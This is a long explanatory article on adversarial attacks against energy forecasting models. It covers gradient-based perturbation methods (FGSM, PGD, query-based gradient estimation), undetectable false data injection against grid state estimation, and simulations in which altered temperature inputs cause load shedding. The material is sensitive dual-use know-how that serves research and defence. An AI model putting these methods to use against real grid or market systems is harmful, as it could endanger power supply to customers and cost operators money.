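# Adversarial attacks on energy forecasts: altered inputs, intercepted forecast streams and robust training

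## How energy forecasts are made and used, and where they can be altered

An adversarial attack on an energy forecast is a deliberate change to data that leads somebody to act on a wrong prediction of electricity demand, wind or solar output, or electricity prices. Power systems depend on these predictions because generation has to match consumption at every moment and many power plants need hours of notice before they can produce. Grid operators use forecasts to plan the next day's generation and to keep last-minute corrections small; owners of wind and solar plants use them to time maintenance and to trade, as *Internet of Predictable Things (IoPT) Framework to Increase Cyber-Physical System Resiliency* (2021) describes. Factories and some households move consumption to hours when they expect electricity to be cheap. Much of the data behind these forecasts comes from outside the organisation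 that uses them, so an attacker may be able to do damage without breaking into a company's network or a grid's control room.

### One forecast, from thermometer to factory

The managers of an aluminium smelter in Germany might want to run it hard tomorrow while power is cheap and throttle back while it is expensive. To plan this, they need a forecast of the day-ahead price, which a single auction sets for each interval of the next day. In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, Kortmann and Cramer (2026) built a forecasting model for this market. The model's inputs show how long the chain of data behind one price forecast can be.

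Energy forecasts start with measurements from thermometers, wind gauges and electricity meters. A weather service turns the weather measurements into forecasts of temperature, wind and sunshine, and other organisations use those to forecast wind output, solar output and electricity demand, which engineers call load. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Tan and Zhang, 2019) describes models that take recent load, temperatures, and indicators such as the hour and whether the day falls on a weekend, and predict load between an hour and a day ahead. Engineers train such a model on recorded temperatures, but in daily use it needs forecast temperatures, which mostly come from an external service. An operator can therefore keep the model itself secure and still have to accept outside data every day.

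Kortmann and Cramer's price model for the smelter takes in day-ahead forecasts of load, onshore wind, offshore wind and solar output, plus the previous day's prices. Load minus wind and solar generation is the residual load (some authors write "net load"), which other plants have to cover. It explains much of the price, because expensive plants stay off when it is low, as on a windy, sunny Sunday. The model predicts all 24 hourly prices for the next day at once. The German market moved to quarter-hour intervals in October 2025, so there are now 96 prices a day. An optimisation program then turns the predicted prices into a production schedule.

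Kortmann and Cramer used a small neural network. Neural networks are displacing older statistical methods in this field because they are more accurate. But Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in their encyclopedic review *Forecasting*, still consider exponential smoothing, a weighted average that favours recent values, valuable and quite robust. Companies can also use newer pretrained forecasting models, such as TimeGPT or TimesFM, which are large general-purpose time-series models that don't have to be trained for the task.

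A forecast stream is a regular delivery of forecasts from one party or system to another. The smelter depends on four of them, each produced by someone else's model. The error from a false temperature can therefore pass through two models before it reaches the smelter. Kortmann and Cramer note that the altered inputs they study could arise indirectly, from attacks on load and generation forecasts upstream.

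### The decisions at the end of the chain

Grid operators use load forecasts to make two linked decisions. In unit commitment they choose, usually a day ahead, which power plants to start, and in economic dispatch they decide how much each running plant should produce. Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Data Poisoning*, a review of attacks on machine learning in power grids, that too high a forecast can make operators start unneeded generators or draw on storage, which wastes money and energy. Too low a forecast can leave them short of power, and they may then have to cut customers off (load shedding).

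A battery trader has a simpler problem, which is to buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive. *Adversarial Attacks on Demand Side Management of a Grid-Scale Battery Storage* (Cramer, 2024) simulates a 1,200 kilowatt-hour battery. On 1 July 2019, its optimiser used an unaltered forecast to charge the battery between midnight and 4 am and discharge it between 5 and 7 am, when prices peaked, then repeated a similar cycle later in the day. The trader's profit depends much more on whether the forecast puts the hours in the right order by price than on whether it gets the price level right.

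The smelter resembles the battery but has more constraints. Shifting its consumption in time in response to prices or requests is called industrial demand response. Demand-side management is the broader term for all measures that shape consumption rather than generation. In Kortmann and Cramer's model of a flexible plant, the optimiser minimises the sum of price times power over the day. The plant must keep power between a minimum and a maximum, change it no faster than the equipment allows, make the full daily output, and end the day with the product store as full as it was in the morning. These limits also restrict an attacker, since a false price can shift production only as far as the equipment allows.

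Smart meters in homes have two-way communication, which lets a utility collect detailed consumption data and vary the price to steer demand (Hatalis, Venkitasubramaniam and Kishore, 2019). A single home draws too little power for one false signal to disrupt the grid. But Hatalis and colleagues warn that an attack on some loads may affect others, because load management works by feedback.

### How wrong is a wrong forecast?

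Three error measures recur in this literature. Write y for the true value in an interval and ŷ for the forecast.

- Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average of |y − ŷ|.
- Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is the average of |y − ŷ| / |y|, as a percentage.
- Root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average of (y − ŷ)².

Suppose the load is 50 gigawatts in each of four hours and the forecast misses by 1, 1, 1 and 5 gigawatts. The MAE is 2 gigawatts, the MAPE is 4% and the RMSE is about 2.6 gigawatts. The RMSE is higher than the MAE because squaring the errors gives the 5-gigawatt miss more weight. MAPE divides each error by the actual value, so it can become very large when that value is near zero. This makes it poorly suited to solar output at dusk and to electricity prices, which can fall to zero or below.

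Most forecasters measure how far a forecast is from what actually happened. Kortmann and Cramer instead compare the attacked forecast with the unattacked one, to isolate the effect of the attack. Both methods are reasonable, but their figures are not directly comparable.

None of these measures captures the damage to a decision, and an attack that produces a small MAE can cost more than one that produces a large MAE. Suppose a factory must run for one of two hours, with true prices of €40 and €60 per megawatt-hour. If the forecast is €140 and €160, it is off by €100 in both hours, but the factory still picks the cheaper hour. If the forecast is €51 and €49, the MAE is only €11, but the factory runs in the more expensive hour and pays an extra €20 per megawatt-hour. The decision loss is this extra cost, at true prices and loads, of acting on an altered forecast instead of the unaltered one.

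### What an attacker changes, how much, and with what knowledge

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to input data, calculated to make a model's output wrong in a way the attacker wants. Attackers calculate it using gradients, which measure how sensitive the model's output is to each input. Kortmann and Cramer distinguish untargeted attacks, which push the output as far as possible from the correct one, from targeted attacks, which push it towards an output the attacker has chosen.

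Attacks on forecasting models differ mainly in their timing. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the inputs of a model that is already trained, such as tomorrow's temperatures. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the model's training data, such as three years of archived temperatures. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the same division in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In energy forecasting, the same false meter reading can do both. It is evasion when it enters tomorrow's forecast as recent load, and poisoning if the operator stores it and retrains the model on it next month. The attacker does not have to be an outsider. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Energy Storage Facility* (2022) considers customers who upload false consumption data because they stand to gain from a distorted load forecast.

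The attack budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any input. Some papers call it the attack rate. Chen and colleagues express it in degrees of temperature. Kortmann and Cramer use standard deviations, so for a wind forecast with a standard deviation of 10 gigawatts, ε = 0.1 would allow a change of 1 gigawatt. From plots of altered inputs, they judged 0.1 to be about the largest budget at which a person would miss the changes, but they did not test this with real operators. Even a small change can reveal an attack if it produces an implausible value, such as solar output at midnight, so Kortmann and Cramer remove such values from their attacks. Chen and colleagues note that one can also limit an attacker by the number of altered entries or by the average change.

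Lastly, attacks differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internal parameters, which a black-box attacker lacks. Kortmann and Cramer ran only white-box attacks, which represent a worst case. They concede that a real attacker would seldom have the parameters and that black-box attacks generally do less harm.

However, "black-box" attackers differ in what they know. The black-box attacker of Chen and colleagues knows which family of model the operator uses, and has either similar historical data or the chance to query the model a limited number of times. In the terms of *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field by Biggio and Roli (2017), the version with similar data would be gray-box. Cramer's attacker knows neither the price model nor the optimiser, but sees what goes into the company and what comes out. All these attackers can work around the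 gaps in their knowledge by training a surrogate model, an imitation of the target, and calculating perturbations on it.

### Three kinds of interception

Interception means reading, and possibly altering, a forecast stream between sender and receiver. That definition covers three quite different acts.

An attacker may read data without altering it. Cramer's attacker collects the residual load forecasts the battery company receives and the buy and sell commitments it sends out, then uses these pairs to train a surrogate model of the company's whole decision process. This does not disrupt the company's operations, so the company has little to notice.

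The same attacker may then alter a forecast that another model takes as input. In Cramer's scenario, the attacker alters the incoming residual load forecasts but not the outgoing trades. The company's own price model works correctly but produces false prices because its inputs are false. A model whose output changes little when its inputs change a little limits the damage. Adversarial training aims to produce such a model by training it on perturbations that engineers recalculate against it as it learns. The usual worry is a loss of clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on unaltered data.

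An attacker may also alter the final forecast, or the price signal itself, after every model has finished. *Investigating the Impacts of Cyber-Attacks on Pricing Data of Home Energy Management* (Anuebunwa and Pillai, 2018) examines attacks on the prices that home energy systems receive. Making the forecasting model more robust cannot help, because its output was correct until the attacker changed it in transit. Ordinary security measures can help, such as authenticated messages, a second source and a plausibility check at the receiving end. NIST similarly leaves attacks on the platforms around a model to traditional cybersecurity. These attacks are also easier than attacks on the model, because the attacker doesn't have to imitate a model and can send any false price that the receiver will accept.

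Whether an attacker has altered an input or a final forecast depends on who receives the stream. A load forecast is a final forecast for the grid operator, who uses it to schedule plants, but an input for the smelter, which uses it to predict prices. Cramer's company computes its price forecasts inside its own network, where the attacker cannot reach them. If a company buys price forecasts from a vendor, an attacker could alter them between the vendor and the company, and a more robust model at the vendor would not prevent this.

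### "False data injection" and "adversarial attack"

Two research communities use different terms for this subject, and "false data injection" comes from power engineering. In *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011, extending a 2009 conference paper) studied how control centres estimate a grid's current state from meter readings. In the simplified linear version, the readings z depend on the unknown state x through z = Hx + e, where the matrix H describes the layout and lines of the grid and e is measurement error. There are usually more meters than unknowns, so the control centre can check the readings against one another. It computes an estimate x̂ and raises an alarm if the mismatch ‖z − Hx̂‖ exceeds a threshold.

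Liu and colleagues proved that an attacker can change the readings without setting off this alarm. If the attacker adds a = Hc to the readings, for any vector c, the estimate shifts by exactly c and the mismatch does not change. For example, an attacker who raises the reading of one of two meters on the same line by 10 can avoid adding to the mismatch by raising the other by 10 too. In simulations on a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker in most cases needed to control only 10 meters to introduce a chosen error into one state variable. The attacker must know H, which changes with maintenance and outages and which power companies normally keep inside their control centres.

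The term "adversarial" comes from machine learning. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) gave the name "adversarial examples" to images altered too slightly for people to see but enough to make a network misclassify them. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) described the changes as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations", which distinguishes them from random noise. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still classified 51% correctly; calculated changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. Some of the altered images also misled networks trained on different data, which is why attacks through a surrogate model can work. Biggio and Roli object to dating the field from these papers.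 By 2004 researchers had shown that a few well-chosen changes to an email could trick a spam filter, and by 2006 others had distinguished attacks on a model's training from attacks on its use.

Liu and colleagues' attacker chooses false readings that satisfy a known equation, so the readings can be as large as the attacker likes. An adversarial perturbation instead exploits a learned function's sensitivity to its inputs, and it has to stay small. A load forecaster has no exact equation that tomorrow's temperature must satisfy, so the attacker is constrained by a budget, a limit on the perturbation's size, rather than by an alarm. Chen and colleagues justify their budget as a way to get past the operator's bad-data checks.

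Forecasting papers have since mixed the vocabularies. Chen and colleagues use "adversarial attacks" in their title and "data injection" in the text, and *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019) describes an attacker who "adversarially injects false data" into a model's inputs. Kortmann and Cramer observe that many authors treat the terms as interchangeable. Agah and colleagues find an overlap with poisoning as well. "False data injection" in a title may therefore mean an attack on a state estimator, on a forecast's inputs or on its training data, and readers can tell which only from the set-up.

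### Where the research has gone

Research has covered this chain unevenly. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2024), in *Resiliency of forecasting methods in different application areas of smart grids*, grouped studies by application, from load and generation to markets and attack detection, and criticised the "unsymmetrical attention to different sectors". Drawing on that review, Kortmann and Cramer contrast the many studies of load and generation forecasts with price forecasting, which they call "rather unexplored". In related work on markets, Alsharif, Anagnostopoulos and Marnerides, in *Energy Market Manipulation via False-Data Injection Attacks* (2025), similarly found several studies of how false-data injection affects grid operation but too little on how it affects market outcomes. Poisoning has been studied less than evasion, which Agah and colleagues attribute to the common assumption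 that training is secure. According to Kortmann and Cramer, the first study of adversarial attacks on industrial demand response appeared in 2024, five years after Chen and colleagues attacked load forecasts.

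## Theory: how a harmful change to the input is calculated

Most attacks on forecasting models use the same calculation, which researchers borrowed from image recognition. The attacker works out how strongly the forecast reacts to each input, then moves every input as far as the attack budget allows in the direction that does harm. Researchers had to adapt this method because a forecast is a series of numbers rather than a label such as "cat", and because its inputs arrive over time.

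### What the attacker wants the forecast to be

Unlike a label, which is either right or wrong, a forecast can be too high, too low, or right on average but wrong in every hour. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues, 2023) therefore divides attacks on forecasts by their goal. In the formulas below, x is the model's inputs, δ the perturbation, f(x + δ) the resulting forecast and y the true values. The loss L, such as the mean squared error, measures the distance between two series. The attacker may choose any δ that changes no input by more than ε.

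- Untargeted: maximise L(f(x + δ), y).
- Semi-targeted: maximise L(f(x + δ), y) while keeping the forecast within limits, such as a ≤ f(x + δ) ≤ b in every interval.
- Targeted: minimise L(f(x + δ), y*), where y* is a forecast of the attacker's choosing.

An untargeted attacker cannot control how large the error becomes, and may produce a forecast so odd that somebody notices. Limits on the forecast reduce that risk. Heinrich and colleagues enforce them by subtracting a penalty from the loss whenever the forecast falls outside the limits. They give the penalty a weight of 1,000 so that it far exceeds any increase in loss the attacker would gain by breaking the limits.

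Chen and colleagues' attacks, which push a load forecast up or down as far as possible, count as semi-targeted in this scheme. *Targeted Attacks on Timeseries Forecasting* (Govindarajulu, Amballa and colleagues, 2023) adds two variations. One caps the forecast, which could hide a coming peak, and the other confines the attack to a chosen time window. To push a forecast up or down, the paper sets the target y* to y + |y| or y − |y|, which for electricity demand means double the load or zero. A small perturbation won't move the forecast that far, but the target only has to give the attack a direction.

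Kortmann and Cramer built a targeted attack on price forecasts that mirrors the day's forecast prices around their mean. On a day with a mean of €60, an hour forecast at €80 gets a target of €40. Their untargeted attack shifted the whole price profile downwards, while the mirror attack left the mean almost unchanged but made expensive hours look cheap. That matters more to a buyer who uses the forecast only to decide when to run equipment.

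The formulas for untargeted and semi-targeted attacks contain y, tomorrow's true load or wind output, which nobody knows at the time of the attack. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (Chao, Ma and Zhang, 2025) replaces y with a reference load, which the attacker estimates from past load profiles or a surrogate forecast. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by maximising or minimising the forecast itself. A laboratory test that uses the true values gives the attacker slightly more information than a real attacker would have.

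### The one-step method

Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to input i, that is, how fast the loss rises as that input rises. For small changes,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

Each term depends on only one input, so the attacker can maximise them separately. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = +ε, and if it is negative, δᵢ = −ε. In short,

δ = ε · sign(g),

and the loss rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs only one gradient calculation, by the same procedure that engineers use to train the network. A targeted attacker measures the loss against y* instead and reverses the sign, to bring the forecast closer to the target.

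When the loss is the squared error of a single forecast value, gᵢ equals 2(f(x) − y) times the forecast's sensitivity to input i. An untargeted attack therefore pushes the forecast further in the direction of its existing error. If the attacker substitutes the unaltered forecast for y, f(x) − y is zero, so the gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the input unchanged. The attacker then needs a different reference value or a random first step.

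### An example with 24 temperatures

Suppose a load forecast depends on 24 hourly temperatures and rises by 10 MW for each degree Fahrenheit added to any one of them, as on a hot day when people run air conditioners. An attacker who can change each temperature by at most 1°F raises all 24 by 1°F, and the forecast rises by 24 × 10 = 240 MW.

If each temperature goes up or down by 1°F at random, most of the changes cancel. The forecast moves by zero on average, with a standard deviation of 10 × √24, or about 49 MW. All 24 changes would line up by chance only about once in 8.4 million tries. With n equally important inputs, an attacker can move the forecast √n times as far as the standard deviation from random changes. That is about 5 times as far here, and would be about 49 times as far with 2,400 inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues made the same point about images, where the largest change to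 any one pixel stays tiny but the effects add up over all the pixels. Heinrich and colleagues therefore use random noise only as a weak baseline attack. An operator who tests a forecasting model by adding random noise to its inputs will badly underestimate what an attacker could do.

Real weights differ in size and sign. For any linear model f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ,

|change in forecast| ≤ ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

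The attacker reaches this limit by raising inputs with positive weights and lowering those with negative ones. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives the equivalent bound for linear classifiers and notes that it is tight. If the budget is in standard deviations, the weights must be in megawatts per standard deviation.

The bound can be large even when a model looks stable in ordinary use. Suppose a model uses temperatures from two neighbouring weather stations, with weights of +50 MW per degree for one and −40 MW per degree for the other. The two temperatures nearly always rise and fall together, and when both rise by a degree, the forecast rises by only 10 MW. An attacker who raises one and lowers the other by a degree moves the forecast by 90 MW. Tests on unaltered data would barely reveal this sensitivity, because the two temperatures almost never move in opposite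 directions in those data.

The model's ordinary error comes on top. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, show that the worst-case squared error of a linear model is exactly

(|y − f(x)| + ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|))².

If the forecast in the 24-temperature example was already off by 100 MW, the attacker can increase the error to 340 MW. Robust training looks for the weights that make this worst-case error as small as possible, which is a min-max problem.

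An attacker may also have to limit how many inputs they change, to be less conspicuous. In a linear model, the best inputs to change are then those with the largest absolute weights. If four afternoon temperatures had weights of 40 MW per degree and the other twenty had weights of 4 MW per degree, changing only those four by one degree each would shift the forecast by 160 MW, out of a possible 240 MW. Chao and colleagues apply this idea to neural networks by altering only the weather entries with the largest gradients. On all seven building types they tested, changing ten entries per step raised the error more than a standard attack did. Their algorithm chooses ten entries anew at each step, so the final perturbation may change more than ten in total.

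### What changes for a neural network

A neural network has no fixed weight for each input, so FGSM uses the network's gradients, which change with the inputs. The method is therefore exact for a linear model but only approximate for a network. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the approximation is often good because designers build networks from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train, which leaves them "too linear to resist" such attacks.

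A single gradient step can still miss a harmful change. Suppose the forecast does not change with temperature between 60 and 70°F, when people use neither heating nor cooling, and rises by 10 MW per degree above 70°F. At 69.5°F the gradient is zero, so FGSM leaves the temperature unchanged, even though raising it by 1°F would add 5 MW to the forecast.

Iterated methods deal with this by taking smaller steps and recalculating the gradient after each one:

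x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = clip(x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(g⁽ᵏ⁾)).

Here α is the step size and k is the step number. If a step moves an input more than ε from its original value, clipping sets it to the nearest edge of the allowed range. With an original temperature of 60°F, an ε of 1°F and steps of 0.4°F, the attacker raises the temperature to 60.4°F, then 60.8°F, then 61.2°F, which clipping reduces to 61°F. If the gradient changes sign, the next step lowers the temperature instead.

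Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, credit this basic iterative method (BIM) to Kurakin and colleagues, and projected gradient descent (PGD) to Madry and colleagues. PGD adds a random starting point within the budget. In the temperature example, a random start has a one-in-four chance of landing above 70°F, where the gradient is no longer zero. Heinrich and colleagues, however, call their attack PGD but leave out the random start because it made no significant difference in their preliminary tests.

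More steps don't always make an attack stronger. In one test by Su and colleagues on road-traffic data, FGSM and BIM both raised the mean squared error of a forecasting network called TimesNet by 86%. The results would be identical if the signs of the gradients never changed between steps, so the network may have been close to linear within the budget. PGD raised the error by only 60%, probably because Su and colleagues used ten steps of a tenth of the budget each, which is too little movement to make up for a poor starting point.

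An iterated attack gives only a lower bound on the damage an attacker could do, because a stronger attack may exist. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* warns of gradient masking, which occurs when a defence makes the loss curve so sharply around the training data that gradients no longer point towards the worst inputs. Attacks that follow the gradient then fail even though the model is still vulnerable.

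### Attacks without the model's parameters

An attacker without the parameters cannot calculate gradients directly, but there are two ways round this. One is to estimate them by querying the model. The attacker raises one input slightly, notes the forecast, lowers the same input slightly, and notes the forecast again:

gradient for input i ≈ [f(x with xᵢ + h) − f(x with xᵢ − h)] / 2h.

If the forecast is 8,001 MW when the attacker raises the temperature by 0.1°F and 7,999 MW when they lower it by 0.1°F, the gradient is (8,001 − 7,999) / 0.2 = 10 MW per degree. The attacker repeats this for every input, then proceeds as in a white-box attack. Chen et al. and Chao et al. both use this method.

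Each step takes two queries per input, so the 24-temperature example needs 48 queries per step and 480 for ten steps. Chao and colleagues' model reads 72 hours of four weather variables, so it needs 576 queries per step. Making this many queries is easy if the attacker can send made-up inputs to an online forecasting service, and Chen and colleagues point to companies that sell forecasts this way. It is much harder if the attacker can only tamper with the weather feed of an operator that makes one forecast a day. One step in the 24-temperature example would then take 48 days, and the real weather would change between queries.

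The attacker can also calculate the change on a surrogate model. Chen and colleagues compared this method with querying the target, limiting changes to the input to 4°F. Querying raised the mean absolute percentage error of one recurrent network from 1.5% to 11.9%, while the surrogate raised it to 9.0%. The researchers attribute the difference to queries measuring the target itself. Their surrogate had the advantage of belonging to the same family of models as the target and learning from the same data. They acknowledge that less data or different data could weaken the attack.

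In the linear example, the attacker needs only the signs of the weights, so a perturbation calculated on a surrogate model can also work on the target. If the surrogate gets 20 of the 24 signs right, 20 temperatures push the forecast in the intended direction and four push it the other way, for a total of 200 − 40 = 160 MW, or two-thirds of the maximum. Two models that both learned that heat raises demand will have mostly the same signs, even if the sizes of their weights differ. Goodfellow and colleagues also explain this transfer between models by the near-linear behaviour of networks, but five years later Chen and colleagues still called the reason for it an open question.

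Attacks transfer less reliably when the surrogate and target models are built differently. Su and colleagues used each of four networks in turn as a surrogate for the other three. On electricity consumption data, their strongest attack raised the mean squared error by an average of 26% when the surrogate and target were the same network, and by 8% when they were different. The FGSM perturbations that raised TimesNet's error by 86% changed the other three networks' errors by between −3% and +2%. The success of a surrogate attack therefore depends heavily on how well the attacker guesses the target's model type.

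### One altered value for each moment

A forecasting model typically reads a window of recent data, makes a forecast, then moves the window forward and repeats. Su and colleagues used windows of 96 readings, so Tuesday noon's reading appears in 96 successive windows. Earlier attacks calculated a separate perturbation for every window. They might raise the noon reading by 10% in one window and lower it by 10% in the next, which a real attacker cannot do once the operator has stored the reading.

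Su and colleagues require a timestamp's altered value to be the same in every window that contains it. They add up the gradients for that timestamp across those windows, then change the value in the direction of the total. Suppose three windows have gradients of +10, +10 and −15 for the same reading. An attacker who could alter the reading separately in each window would gain 35 per unit of change, but one who must use the same value in all three would gain only 5.

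Requiring a single value per timestamp made attacks much weaker in Su and colleagues' test on TimesNet and the traffic data. Gradient attacks that could give the same timestamp different values in different windows raised the mean squared error by 60% to 105%, while their own method, which used one value per timestamp, raised it by 15%. When they made FGSM consistent by picking one of its conflicting values at random, the increase fell from 86% to 4%. This comparison covers one network and one dataset, which was not from the energy sector, but it gives reason to discount white-box results from attacks that treat each window separately.

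The constraint matters most for measured data, such as past load. It matters less for weather forecasts because weather services reissue them, and the predicted temperature for Tuesday noon, for example, normally changes a little with each update. An attacker who intercepts a forecast stream could alter each update differently without contradicting a stored record, although large jumps might look suspicious.

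### Attacks on data that are still arriving

Su and colleagues' attacker still has an unrealistic advantage because it uses readings that don't exist yet. To choose the value for Tuesday noon, it adds up gradients from windows that run until Saturday. A live attacker must commit to each value as the reading comes in.

In *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2019) say they were the first to study this problem, in which an attacker sees only the data that has already arrived and can alter only the data still to come. Waiting gives the attacker more information but leaves fewer points to alter. They first calculated attacks using the complete data, then trained a network to imitate those attacks from partial data. On spoken commands, the real-time attack succeeded at most 43.5% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best attack that used the complete data.

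That gap is only partly due to the live attacker not having the rest of the recording. The attack played short bursts of noise at chosen moments, and the live attacker's timing was off by 0.114 seconds on average. The imitating network was still off by 0.109 seconds when it was given the whole recording, so most of the timing error came from imperfect imitation, which better training might reduce.

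*Online Adversarial Attacks* (2021) studies an attacker with a different limit, who may alter only a few of the data points in a stream and cannot revisit a decision. *ROOM* (2022) describes iterative attacks as too slow to use against real-time systems, but an attacker altering a day-ahead forecast would usually have minutes or hours. A day-ahead weather forecast also delivers all 24 temperatures at once, so someone who intercepts it can see the whole day before altering any of it, which makes it easier to attack than live meter readings.

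*INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) studies a live attack on forecasts of electricity consumption. The attacker knows the model's parameters but stores only a limited amount of recent data, and alters fewer than 10% of time steps. The attacker starts an attack when the model's prediction interval, the range in which the true value should fall with a given probability, is wider than about 90% of recent ones. On minute-by-minute data from households, this selective attack produced errors up to 2.42 times as large as those from an attack that altered a similar share of steps but ignored the intervals.

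The figure of 2.42 compares one attack with another, not with the model's normal error. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues measured the error only at the steps they attacked. They describe a wide interval as a sign of high confidence, but it normally indicates low confidence, so their attacker seems to choose moments when the forecast would be poor anyway. Some of the difference may come from that choice rather than from the perturbation. They did not compare their attacker with one who has all the data, so they did not measure how much not seeing the future weakens an attack on their energy forecasts.

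### The access that the theory assumes

All these calculations assume that an attacker can already change the model's inputs, and most also assume that the attacker knows the model's parameters, can query it or has data to train a surrogate. Chao and colleagues argue that an attacker might tamper with external weather data on its way to the operator, and that outsiders might be able to query forecasting models because utilities increasingly run them on cloud platforms. These arguments are plausible, but the experiments assume this access and attack models that the researchers trained themselves. The mathematics can show that changing 24 temperatures by 1°F shifts a forecast by 240 MW, but researchers would have to study deployed systems to learn whether anyone can change those temperatures on their way to a real grid operator.

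## Laboratory tests on load forecasts

In 2019, Chen and colleagues carried out what they believed was the first security evaluation of load forecasting in grid operations. They trained three neural networks on real data, attacked them by altering only the temperature inputs, and ran the false forecasts through a simulated plant schedule to see whether customers would lose power. Later researchers have tried other inputs, grids and decisions.

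### Four degrees of temperature

Chen and colleagues used day-ahead weather forecasts for Zurich, Basel, Lucerne and other cities, along with hourly Swiss electricity demand from January 2015 to May 2017, which was normally between 6,500 and 9,500 MW. They tested a feed-forward network, which takes in all the recent hours at once; a recurrent network, which reads the hours in order; and an LSTM, a recurrent network with a longer memory. The attacker could change any temperature by up to 4°F (2.2°C). The table gives each network's mean absolute percentage error.

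| Network | Unaltered temperatures | Attack through a surrogate | Attack by querying the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| LSTM | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

The errors grew six- to eightfold. Even perturbations of at most 1°F moved the recurrent network's forecast by more than 500 MW in some hours, and perturbations of up to 5°F moved it by more than 1,200 MW. Calculating a perturbation took less than 0.6 seconds on a laptop, which is fast enough for an attacker to falsify a day-ahead forecast.

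Weather that is half a degree Celsius warmer surely doesn't change Swiss demand by 500 MW, or 5 to 8%, so the network had learned a sensitivity that real demand does not have. Its ordinary accuracy did not reveal this, probably because the attacker can combine rises and falls that were rare in its training data, as in the example of the two neighbouring weather stations.

The surrogate results are a favourable case for the attacker, because the surrogate learned from the same data as the target.

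### From the forecast to the plant schedule

Chen and colleagues' simulated power system had seven generators with a total capacity of 11,900 MW, a single national load and no power lines. The operator used the day-ahead forecast to schedule the cheapest set of generators that could meet forecast demand plus a 3% reserve. The schedule had to respect each generator's minimum running and resting times and its ramp limit, the most its output can change from one hour to the next. The next day, the operator had to meet the actual load using only the scheduled generators, and cut customers off if they could not cover it.

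A forecast that is too low does more harm in this system than one that is too high. Suppose there are two plants of 5,000 MW each and the true load is 6,000 MW. If an attacker pushes the forecast down to 4,800 MW, the operator starts only one plant and is 1,000 MW short the next day. If the true load is 4,500 MW and the attacker pushes the forecast up to 5,500 MW, the operator starts a second plant unnecessarily, which wastes fuel and start-up costs but still leaves enough power to meet the load.

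To test the effect of forecasts that are too low, Chen and colleagues ran the attack over ten weeks of data with a budget of 4°F. The surrogate attack led to load shedding on 27% of days and the querying attack on 31%. In one example, the operator left a 1,500 MW generator off because of the false forecast, and the midday load exceeded the forecast by more than 1,000 MW. Ramp violations were more common, occurring on 90% of days with the surrogate attack and 86% with the querying attack. They occur when the false forecast understates how steeply demand will rise, for example in the early morning, and the scheduled plants cannot increase their output fast enough.

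The researchers tested high forecasts on three weeks of data. Small temperature changes added little cost, mostly for extra start-ups. Larger changes sometimes produced a completely different schedule. The system normally cost about $72,000 an hour to run, and on some days the extra cost was four to five times that amount. If that was the extra cost for the whole day, as seems likely, those days cost about a fifth more than usual.

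The operator ran short on fewer than a third of days, even though the average error of 10 to 12% was much larger than the 3% reserve, probably because plants come in large blocks. An operator who needs 7,200 MW may have to start 8,000 MW of plant, and the surplus absorbs much of the error. The share of days with load shedding therefore depends heavily on the sizes of the fleet's seven generators and could be very different for another fleet. It also counts days rather than energy, so a shortfall of 5 MW for an hour counts as much as one of 1,000 MW all afternoon.

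Chen and colleagues do not report how often the schedule broke ramp limits with unaltered forecasts, so readers cannot tell how many of those 60 or so days were due to the attack.

The simulated operator also has unusually few ways to respond. It cannot import power or start plants at short notice, and it receives no revised forecast in the morning, when the load is already rising above the prediction. It never becomes suspicious, even after weeks of forecasts that are about 10% too low, so the 70 days are better read as 70 separate first attacks than as a campaign that an attacker could sustain for ten weeks. Chen and colleagues expected their simplifications to understate the damage, because they had left out the limits on power lines, which leave a real operator fewer ways to cover a shortfall.

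### Choosing which forecasts to falsify

*Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*, by the same group, added the power lines and used two standard test grids with 14 and 118 buses (the points where lines, plants or customers connect). Every load now had its own forecast, and the attacker could falsify only some of them.

Unlike the ramp figures, this experiment had a baseline, in which the operator used unaltered forecasts and never had to shed load. Both grids had generating capacity of more than 1.5 times their yearly peak demand, so any shortage came from plants that the schedule had left switched off or from overloaded lines.

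An attacker who wants to do the most damage has to solve three nested problems: which false forecasts to choose, which schedule the operator will then pick as the cheapest, and how the operator will run that schedule as cheaply as possible under the real load the next day. The combined problem is too hard to solve exactly, so the researchers used a greedy search. The attacker looks for a generator or line close to one of its limits and picks a load next to it. They calculate the highest and lowest forecasts they can produce for that load, work out the operator's schedule for each, and keep the forecast more likely to change the schedule. They repeat this with other loads until the schedule changes or they reach the maximum number of loads they are allowed to target.

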